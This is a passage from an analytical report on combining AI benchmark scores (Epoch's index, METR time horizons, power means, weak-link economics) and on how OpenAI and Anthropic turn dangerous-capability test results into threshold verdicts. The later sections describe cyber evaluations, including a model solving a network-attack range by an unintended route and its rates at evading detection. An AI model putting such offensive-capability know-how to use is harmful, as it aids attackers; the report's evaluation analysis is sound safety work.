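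Nobody sets the weights in this index by hand. A test influences a model's score most when the model is on the steep part of the test's curve. With a slope of 0.2, one more point of ability adds 5 percentage points to a test score of 50%, about 1 to a score of 95% and 0.2 to a score of 99%. A handful of wrongly marked answers could hide a change of 0.2 percentage points. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the trade-off this creates for test designers. Spreading the same number of questions over a wider range of difficulties covers a wider range of ability but measures it less precisely.

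Statistical fitting has drawbacks too. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its field. The index also doesn't correct for near-duplicate tests, so five similar coding tests give coding extra weight. Adding new results means refitting all the scores, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

### METR's time horizon

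METR, a research nonprofit, expresses ability as a length of time, which is easier to grasp. A model's *time horizon* is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, such as 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Human experts attempt them against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count about four human attempts per task, but 29% of the tasks had no usable measurements and rely on an expert's value instead. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve:

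$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human $t$ minutes, $\alpha$ rises with the model's ability, and $\beta$ shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks, and METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Suppose one family has 16 tasks and another has one. The large family would have 16 times the weight of the small one if all tasks counted equally, and the same weight if all families counted equally. Under METR's rule, it has four times the weight. This is a simple way to limit the influence of near-duplicate tasks, though it depends on how METR groups tasks into families.

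Nguyen and Fithian found a bend in the relationship that the formula treats as a straight line. When they estimated each task's difficulty for AI separately, it hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves, which allow for the bend, also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did.

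### Two success rates from one curve

METR reports horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. Both come from the same fitted curve, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Solving the formula for $t$ gives

$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}, \qquad t_{80} = 2^{(\alpha-1.386)/\beta}, \qquad \frac{t_{50}}{t_{80}} = 2^{1.386/\beta},$$

where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2. The gap between the horizons depends only on $\beta$. A model whose success falls gently as tasks get longer has a small $\beta$ and a wide gap.

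*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, lists GPT-5's 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. Among the earlier models, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes against o3's 1 hour 32 minutes, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 tied for the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes. Someone choosing between Grok 4 and o3 would therefore have picked Grok 4 at a 50% success rate and o3 at 80%.

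That reversal may be noise, however. It can only occur if each model has its own $\beta$, because a shared value makes the ratio of the two horizons the same for every model, and the rankings must then agree. Nguyen and Fithian found that the version with a shared $\beta$ predicted better on 11 of 12 measures. The difference between the two models is also small compared with the usual error in time horizons, which METR (2026) puts at about a factor of two in each direction.

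Newer models have much longer horizons, but the estimates are less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If Opus 4.6's curve had the same slope as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be a little over 2 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

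An 80% horizon describes average success on tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the last third. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks and a single broken task could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives an unreliable estimate of about 30 seconds.

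### When each rule reaches a line

The forecast date for reaching a threshold can depend more on the aggregation rule than on the rate of progress. Suppose the mean score on a five-task suite is 40 and rises by 5 points a month, while the weakest task's score is 10 and rises by 2. The mean reaches a threshold of 70 after 6 months, but the minimum takes 30 months. If the other four tasks have equal scores, they start at 47.5 and rise by 5.75 points a month, so the median reaches the threshold after about 4 months.

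Extending these lines further produces another error. The four stronger tasks reach 100 after about 9 months and can rise no further. From then on, the mean gains only 0.4 points a month, all of it from the weakest task, which keeps improving at the same speed as before. A forecaster who extended the early trend would expect a mean of 100 after 12 months, but the actual mean would be about 87.

The date when models reach a given time horizon depends on the success rate required. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 2.5 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 10 months after the 50% horizon does. If they double every seven months, the delay is about 17 months.

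Errors in the horizon change a forecast less than errors in the doubling time. If the horizon estimate is off by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by one doubling time, which is four months at the faster rate. The doubling time matters more as the target gets further away. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, which is 15 months at the faster rate and 27 at the slower one.

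The trend in METR's time horizons is useful because it is steadier than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, a bias that could make the doubling time wrong as well.

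A steady trend can speed up. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon on record was about 5 hours, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 followed within weeks, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

### Anthropic's search for acceleration

Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch index to check whether its models are improving faster than before, which bears on its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be above the trend of earlier models on that index, but its score had large error bars, according to *Section 2*.

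The uncertainty probably comes from a shortage of hard tests, because most tests in the fit were below the model's level. Such tests can show that a model is at least as good as its predecessors, but they do little to measure how much better it is. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If the same holds for Anthropic's points, a 5-point error in a model's score corresponds to a twofold error in its time horizon.

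To look for acceleration, Anthropic compares the slopes of the scores before and after a chosen breakpoint date. For Mythos Preview, the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint. Six made-up quarterly scores can illustrate how the breakpoint changes this ratio: 100, 102, 104, 106, 110 and 120. For simplicity, each slope in this example is the average gain per quarter between the first and last scores of its period.

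| Breakpoint | Gain per quarter before | Gain per quarter after | Ratio | Ratio if the last score were 114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third score | 2.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Fourth score | 2.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Fifth score | 2.5 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

Progress speeds up in every row, but the size of the change depends on the breakpoint and even more on the last score, which belongs to the newest model and is usually the least certain. An analyst who picks the breakpoint after looking at the graph can choose the one that gives the largest ratio. Fixing the breakpoint in advance, or reporting the whole range, avoids this.

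The index also can't show what caused an acceleration. Anthropic attributed the gains in Mythos Preview to human research, partly because it could trace them to particular advances and partly because early claims of large AI contributions had not held up. It added that making staff about four times as productive does not make progress four times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the company's more recent progress. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

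### Dating a particular ability

A smooth rise in an index may not show when models will gain a particular ability, because the index tracks what its tests have in common and a single ability can lag far behind. The note on the limits of time horizons reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If horizons double every four months, that gap amounts to a delay of about two years.

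Tasks that require judgement seem to lag as well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. The broad trend on checkable tasks remained exponential, according to Newsroom America. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anyone who forecasts automated research from the software trend alone has to assume that these abilities keep pace or that research doesn't need them. In some economic models, by contrast, the slowest tasks limit the whole process.

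Converting between indices adds another source of error. Some forecasters use the Epoch index to estimate METR horizons for models that METR has not measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A forecast that treated the estimated horizons as the length of ordinary research work a model can do could be off by that much. The comparison doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly, because the internal tasks differ from METR's self-contained ones.

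The formula behind the Epoch index shows why it is especially hard to predict when models will gain entirely new capabilities. Suppose the best model has an ability of 150 and solves none of the 40 problems on a new test. With a slope of 0.2, its expected score is 0.2% if the test's difficulty is 180 and 0.005% if it is 200, and 40 problems are too few to tell these difficulties apart. But if ability rises by 10 points a year, models will score 50% in three years if the difficulty is 180 and in five years if it is 200. The forecast becomes much firmer once a model solves a few problems.

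A latent score is the best of these rules for measuring general progress, because it has no fixed ceiling and the designer can add harder tests without starting a new series. Time horizons also measure progress in software and are easier to interpret, if the suite contains enough long tasks. A weighted mean suits a fixed set of tasks with known values, as long as scores stay well below the maximum.

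To forecast when a model will gain an ability that requires several skills, a forecaster should forecast each skill separately and take the latest date. In the five-task example, the latest date is month 30, two years after the mean crosses the line. If any one of the skills would be enough, the forecaster should take the earliest date instead.

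## When a weak task limits the whole: minimum, product and power mean

A forecaster who waits for the slowest of several skills is using a minimum, while a forecaster who averages the skills lets the fast ones make up for the slow one. The *power mean* is a family of averages that covers both rules and everything between them. For scores $s_i$ and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, it is

$$M_p = \Big(\sum_i w_i\, s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

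The exponent $p$ sets how much a low score pulls down the combined score. The power mean is the arithmetic mean at $p=1$ and the harmonic mean at $p=-1$. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, the minimum as $p$ falls without limit, and the maximum as $p$ rises without limit. At $p=-10$, a score of 20 adds nearly six million times as much to the sum as a score of 95, so the result depends almost entirely on the low score.

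The table applies the formula, with equal weights, to the three models from the opening example.

| Model | Minimum | $p=-1$ | $p=0$ | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 53.3 | 67.3 | **77** | **82.1** | 95 |
| B | **72** | **74.9** | **75.0** | 75 | 75.0 | 78 |
| C | 50 | 66.5 | 69.3 | 72.4 | 75.5 | **99** |

B's scores are similar across tasks, so its combined score stays near 75 until the rule becomes very strict. A leads only for exponents between about 0.74 and 9, so a slight move from the arithmetic mean toward the geometric mean puts B first.

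A user can choose $p$ by deciding how much a small gain on a weak task should count relative to an equal gain on a strong one. Suppose a model scores 90 on one task and 30 on another, with equal weights. At $p=1$, the two gains count equally. At $p=0$, the gain on the weak task counts three times as much, and at $p=-1$ nine times as much. Under the minimum, a gain on the strong task does not raise the combined score.

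For any exponent other than 1, the position of zero on the scale also matters. If all five tasks were tests with ten options per question, correcting for guessing so that chance performance scores zero would lower A's arithmetic mean only from 77 to 74.4, but its harmonic mean would fall from 53.3 to 37.2. An evaluator who wants to penalise weak scores therefore needs a scale on which zero means no ability.

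### The coherence measure of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. It divides those abilities into ten domains, based on a standard theory of human intelligence, and gives each domain 10% of the total score. Here are the paper's results as percentages of full marks in each domain.

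| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Mean** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gets more than half marks overall, although it stores nothing in long-term memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets excellence in some abilities hide the complete absence of another. Fourati's alternative is to calculate the power mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and average the results, which is the area under the curve divided by its width:

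$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\,dp.$$

| Model | $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0$ | $p=-0.5$ | $p=-1$ | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58, one point more than the original. The area score puts GPT-5 much further from AGI than the mean does, but it also shows a larger relative improvement over GPT-4. GPT-5's area score is more than three times GPT-4's, while its mean is about twice GPT-4's.

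Fourati avoids the pure minimum because it changes only when the weakest domain improves. Both models would score 0, despite GPT-5's gains in reasoning, mathematics and vision. The harmonic mean has nearly the same problem when scores are this uneven.

The area score, however, is sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. Negative exponents don't work with a score of zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. If GPT-5 scored 1% on memory storage instead of 0, its arithmetic mean would rise by 0.1 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 39 and its area score from 24 to about 36. Fourati also imagines a successor that differs only in scoring 30% on memory storage, which would give it an area score of about 54. The first percentage point of memory would therefore add 12 points to the area score and the next 29 together only 18, although a memory that works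 1% of the time is hardly more useful than none.

Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on that test, closer to the model's 24 on the measure than to its arithmetic mean of 58. GPT-4's 7 is likewise close to its 6% on a hard reasoning suite. This is weak evidence, because test scores depend on how hard the questions are, and easier puzzles could have given scores closer to the arithmetic mean.

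The measure is more informative when no score is close to zero. Fourati also applied it to 17 published benchmarks, comparing two models from late 2025. GPT-5.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by arithmetic mean, 58.2 to 56.5, but Sonnet leads by geometric mean, 42.3 to 39.7. The reversal comes from a test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Sonnet 36.2. That gap matters to a buyer who wants an agent to operate ordinary software. Sonnet leads by more under the harmonic mean, 16.8 to 10.8, but three quarters of that lead comes from a set of contest problems on which Sonnet scored 1.6 and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0.

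Gemini 3 Pro had the best area score on those benchmarks, 67%. That figure can't be compared with GPT-5's 24%, because none of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model can keep learning over the long term, so a weakness there can't lower the score even under a strict rule.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Fourati, but they had already conceded the main point. They warned in their paper that a simple sum can hide critical failures, such as a form of amnesia in a system that scores 90% overall, and they recommended publishing all ten scores. They also compared intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which seems inconsistent with using an average.

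Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, blames the equal weights, under which a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage still gets 9 points out of 100 for its speed. Different weights would reduce this problem but not remove it, as the earlier proof about weighted means shows.

The domain scores are averages too. GPT-5's 70 for reasoning includes a zero for adapting to unstated rules, and Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean would lower the 70 to 19. Anyone who thinks a weak ability limits the whole therefore has to decide whether it limits the domain score, the overall score or both.

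### Deriving the rule from the work

The structure of a job can settle the choice of rule. If a job has $n$ steps, the model completes step $i$ with probability $q_i$, and the steps are independent, then

$$P(\text{every step succeeds}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i, \qquad P(\text{at least one succeeds}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i).$$

The product on the left applies when the job needs every step. A model that completes the four steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has a mean of 0.75 and finishes the job 22% of the time. A model with 0.72 on every step has a lower mean but finishes 27% of the time, so the product ranks it higher.

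The product is the geometric mean raised to the power $n$, so for a fixed number of steps it ranks models exactly as the power mean with $p=0$ does, and the evaluator doesn't need to pick an exponent by taste. The geometric mean is still a poor guide to how often a model would finish the whole job. The second model's geometric mean is 0.72 however many steps there are, but with ten such steps it would finish less than 4% of the time.

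The product also shows which improvements help most. Raising the first model's weak step from 0.3 to 0.4 increases its success rate from 22% to 29%, while perfecting one of its strong steps increases it only to 24%.

The formula on the right applies when the steps are alternative routes to the same result. With three routes that each work 30% of the time, at least one works 66% of the time. The mean and the maximum are both 30%, so even a rule based on the best route would understate what the model can do. Many jobs combine the two structures, and for these an evaluator can multiply the success rates of the steps within each route, then combine the routes with the formula on the right.

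One system can have both structures, depending on what someone wants to do with it. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks sooner, because damaging a single link can do great harm. The operator of a supply chain with 20 links needs all of them to work, but an attacker needs to break only one. If the attacker tries every link and has an independent 5% chance of breaking each, the attack succeeds 64% of the time.

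### When the product is wrong

Steps are often not independent. Whether an agent understands the request at the start may determine whether it succeeds at every later step. A model cannot finish a chain more often than it completes the weakest step, so the minimum is an upper limit on its success rate. It reaches that limit only if every run that gets through the weakest step also gets through the others. A model with a minimum of 72% could finish the job 72% of the time, 27% of the time or never.

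Dependence also matters for alternative routes. If all three routes rely on the same piece of knowledge, they may all succeed or fail together, which would lower the chance of success from 66% to 30%. If no two routes ever work at the same time, the chance rises to 90%.

Retries weaken the limit. With three attempts at each step, the uneven model's success rate rises from 22% to 66% and the even model's from 27% to 92%. As with pass@k, this works only if failures are random and someone can tell when a step has failed.

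Outside help can remove the limit completely and reverse the ranking a second time. If a person reliably does the weak step, the uneven model needs to complete only the three steps at 0.9, and the job succeeds 73% of the time. The same help raises the even model's success rate to only 37%. The three models from the opening example show the same effect if their scores are success rates on five necessary steps.

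| Model | Mean | No help | Person does task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **77%** | 14% | **69%** |
| B | 75% | **24%** | 33% |
| C | 72.4% | 16% | 32% |

B is the best model for working alone, but if a colleague can do task 5, B is less than half as likely as A to finish the job. A buyer should leave out the steps that someone else will do before applying a product or a minimum. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities should do the same, because an attacker may already have the skill that the model lacks. The next section covers developers' rules that miss this case because they raise an alarm only if every test score reaches its threshold.

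Software can provide the help too. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. A model that cannot store new memories can reread long notes at every step, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues object that these workarounds create an illusion of generality, and that rereading fails on tasks with days or weeks of accumulated context. That is a good reason not to count the workaround as memory, but the score with the notes and search tool switched on is still the relevant one for predicting whether the system can finish a two-hour job.

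The product is also accurate only if the tests cover the whole job. Leaving out a necessary step makes a model look more capable than it is. If the uneven model completes the missing step half the time, its real success rate is 11%, not 22%. Leaving out an alternative route has the opposite effect, since a fourth route that works half the time would raise the chance of success from 66% to 83%.

Testing the whole job avoids assuming that the steps are independent and reveals steps that nobody thought to list. But the model may almost never complete a long job. If a job has ten independent steps and the model passes each one half the time, it completes the job about once in a thousand runs. A few dozen runs would probably show only failures, while scores for the separate steps would show how far the model has got. Step scores also contain errors, and the lowest of several noisy scores tends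 to underestimate the true minimum, as a later section explains.

### Weak links in economic forecasts

Economists use almost the same formula to predict what automation will do to output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks $Y_i$ that are all necessary. Leaving out the weights, total output is

$$Y = \Big(\sum_i Y_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\Big)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}.$$

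This is a *constant elasticity of substitution* function. The elasticity $\sigma$ describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Apart from a constant factor, the function is a power mean with $p=(\sigma-1)/\sigma$, so each elasticity corresponds to one of the rules above.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Exponent $p$ | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | Falling without limit | Minimum |
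| 0.3 | −2.33 | Between minimum and harmonic mean |
| 0.5 | −1 | Harmonic mean |
| 1 | 0 | Geometric mean |
| Infinite | 1 | Arithmetic mean |

Anyone who uses a mean test score to forecast output assumes that any task can perfectly replace any other. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, which penalizes weak tasks more than any value in Fourati's range.

They defend this value with studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly estimate elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model, these estimates are upper limits on $\sigma$ because the estimates also include machines taking over new tasks. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, while the share of income paid to computers in American private business has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. Extra computing is worth less and less when other tasks hold back production.

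The formula shows what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks. When $\sigma$ is below 1 the exponent is negative, so an infinite $Y_i$ contributes zero to the sum. If those tasks used to account for a share $s$ of spending, the sum shrinks to $1-s$ of its old value, and output rises by a factor of

$$\Big(\frac{1}{1-s}\Big)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

| Share of spending on perfected tasks | $\sigma=0.3$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=0.75$ |
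|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 4 | 64 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Infinitely good software would make the economy 1% or 2% richer. Perfect automation of a third of the economy, roughly the share Jones and Tonetti assume for cognitive work, would add about 19% at their preferred elasticity. But these results depend heavily on the elasticity $\sigma$, especially when few tasks remain, and the historical estimates come from an economy in which people still did a large share of the work.

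These figures also hold the output of the remaining tasks fixed. The gain is larger if the workers whose tasks disappear move to the remaining ones. In an economy that uses only labour, spread equally over equally important tasks, perfecting half the tasks raises output by 35% at $\sigma=0.3$ if the displaced workers stay idle, and by 169% if they all move to the other half. Workers who change tasks raise output where it is weakest, like the colleague who covers a model's weak step.

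Jones and Tonetti's full model allows for such moves and for automated research, which speeds up further automation. In their simulations, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's May 2026 slides, presented five weeks after that version of the paper, put growth on the faster path at 7.3% by 2030 and 13.0% by 2040.

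Their history of automation supports the idea that the number of automated tasks matters more than how well machines do the tasks already automated. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as much. The estimate relies on an unusual source, ChatGPT's judgments of which tasks were automated in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum gap between the yearly improvement of machines and that of people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

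*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to the weight economists give to weak links. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows. Weak links by themselves imply that most of the growth comes late, not that growth is slow. A forecast therefore depends on when machines take over the last few tasks, and a mean score gives little information about that.

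### Predicting automation from mean scores

In the table, at $\sigma=0.3$, perfecting the first 75% of the economy multiplies output by 1.8, while going from 95% to 99% doubles it. A forecaster who assumes output rises in step with a mean score will predict too much growth at first and too little near the end. Hendrycks and colleagues say their AGI score is not a direct predictor of automation.

For a single job, a mean score may not predict whether pay will rise or fall. Automating 75% of the job's tasks can raise wages, because the remaining tasks become the bottleneck and each worker gets more done, but automating all of them removes the need for the worker. Jones gives the example of radiologists, who do more than read scans. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more.

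*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) tries to deal with this by using different rules at different levels. It scores each small action by how readily AI can take it over, each task by its lowest-scoring action, and each occupation by the weighted mean of its task scores. If four actions in a task score 1 and the fifth scores 0, the task scores 0, whereas the mean would be 0.8.

The result depends on how the actions are grouped. An occupation might have five equally important tasks of five actions each, with 20 of the 25 actions scoring 1 and the other five scoring 0. The occupation scores 0.8 if all five zeros belong to one task, but 0 if each task contains one zero. The mean over all actions is 0.8 in both cases. The paper bases its minimum on the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer's model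 multiplies the quality of the steps, which would give the same scores in this example but a score lower than the minimum if every action scored 0.9.

The order of the steps can matter too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the benefit of automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the neighbouring steps, so that no person is needed between them. Suppose AI can do three one-hour steps of a six-hour job, and a person spends half an hour checking each unbroken run of AI work. The company saves two and a half hours if the three steps are consecutive, but only one and a half if they alternate with human steps. Improving the model on a step between two automated ones can therefore save more time than the step takes.

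A mean score predicts time saved reasonably well when the tasks take about the same time and failing one doesn't affect the others, as with a queue of unrelated customer questions. When the tasks are steps in one process, a forecaster needs to know which steps the model still fails, who could do them instead, and how long the checks and handovers would take.

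## How developers turn dangerous-capability results into a threshold verdict

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy define thresholds for dangerous capabilities in words, such as being able to give a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat. Tests produce numbers, so each company has to decide which scores amount to the capability. Part of that decision follows written rules that an outsider could apply to the published scores, and the rest is the judgement of a few people inside the company.

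OpenAI has two main levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories. Its leadership and an internal Safety Advisory Group choose the level after reviewing test results and other evidence. OpenAI explains each verdict in a system card, the report it publishes with a new model. The table draws on OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and on the card for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the verdicts in the last row.

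| Model | Released | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Below High | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Critical | High | High |

### Three cyber tests for GPT-5.2-Codex

OpenAI defines High cyber capability as removing the bottlenecks that keep people from scaling up attacks. As written, a model can meet this definition by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. But when OpenAI analysed past incidents that did severe harm in one of these ways, it found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently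 enough to scale the damage or avoid discovery.

OpenAI therefore chose three tests to match the three skills, and called excelling on all of them "necessary but not sufficient" for High. As with an all-required rule, a poor result on one test can keep a model below High, but here excelling on all three is not enough to place it at High.

| Test | Attempts per task | How attempts combine | GPT-5.2-Codex |
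|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag, professional-level puzzles | 16 | pass@12 | Best result of any OpenAI model to date |
| CVE-Bench, 34 web-application challenges | 3 | pass@1 | Slightly better than its predecessor |
| Cyber Range, 11 simulated networks | 16 | One success is a pass | 8 of 11, against 9 for its predecessor |

The three attempt rules measure different things. A model that solves a range scenario on only 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of passing it, and one that solves it on 20% of attempts has a 97% chance. A pass on the range therefore doesn't show that a model succeeds consistently, and neither does the puzzle score. Only CVE-Bench averages the attempts, but OpenAI calls it a limited measure of cyber risk because flaws in web applications matter less than flaws in operating systems.

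OpenAI nevertheless based its verdict on consistency. It judged GPT-5.2-Codex stronger than earlier models but still below High, because it made mistakes too often for large-scale operations. OpenAI wrote that the CVE-Bench result did not reach its threshold for potentially High capability, but did not give the threshold score in the text.

On the range, GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to solve one of the scenarios, by a route the designers had not intended, but it failed two that its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had solved. The older model therefore solved one more scenario overall, but this is weak evidence that it was better, because a pass can rest on one success in 16 attempts. An attacker could also use both models, which between them passed 10 of the 11 scenarios.

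Irregular's results support OpenAI's caution about calling GPT-5.2-Codex High. The model succeeded on 80% of attempts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 79% at simulated network attacks, but only 49% at evading detection. It solved none of the long scenarios in CyScenarioBench. The mean of the three success rates is 69%, which obscures the weakness that mattered most to OpenAI's argument.

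That argument is incomplete, because the attackers in these incidents needed three skills but didn't need any one tool to supply all three. Suppose a criminal group succeeds 20% of the time at finding exploits and 90% of the time at each of the other two skills, while a model's rates for the three are 90%, 50% and 30%. If the steps are independent, the group working alone completes 16% of its attacks, and the model working alone completes 14%. If the group uses the model only to find exploits, the rate rises to 73%. A rule that required 80% on every skill would not flag this model, even though the model makes up for the group's weakness at finding exploits.

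An all-required rule therefore suits only a threat from beginners who would rely on the model for everything. OpenAI also matches tests to skills loosely. Its table lists the cyber range under finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the same label as the puzzles, and lists no test under automating an attack from start to finish.

### Different standards of proof in one card

OpenAI treated the same model as High in biology, although its results there were also mixed. GPT-5.2-Codex scored highest of any model on one of four tests of laboratory knowledge, matched GPT-5.2 Thinking on another, and fell four points below its predecessor on a third. On the fourth, a set of open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. If OpenAI had required a model to excel on all four tests, GPT-5.2-Codex would have stayed below High.

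OpenAI's stated reason was that it had treated the other GPT-5 models as High. It did not say that one strong result was enough, either. The precedent dates from 2025, when OpenAI made the same decision for GPT-5's reasoning model, as it had earlier for ChatGPT agent. In its explanation of the 2025 decision, copied on the website ConductAtlas, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the reasoning model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen a "precautionary approach".

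In the third category, self-improvement, High means the model is equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. OpenAI concluded that its tests could rule this out for GPT-5.2-Codex.

So the card requires stronger evidence for a High verdict in cybersecurity than in biology. Suppose reviewers think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. The model stays below High if the verdict requires the capability to be more likely than not, but it is rated High if the verdict applies unless the chance is under 5%.

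The second standard makes sense when missing a danger would do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. If it would do 19 times as much harm, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5%. Safeguards that already exist also take little effort to keep. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the protections for that threshold are already in place.

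### How GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI reached its first Critical verdict in two steps. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of internal tests and from expert assessments. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold.

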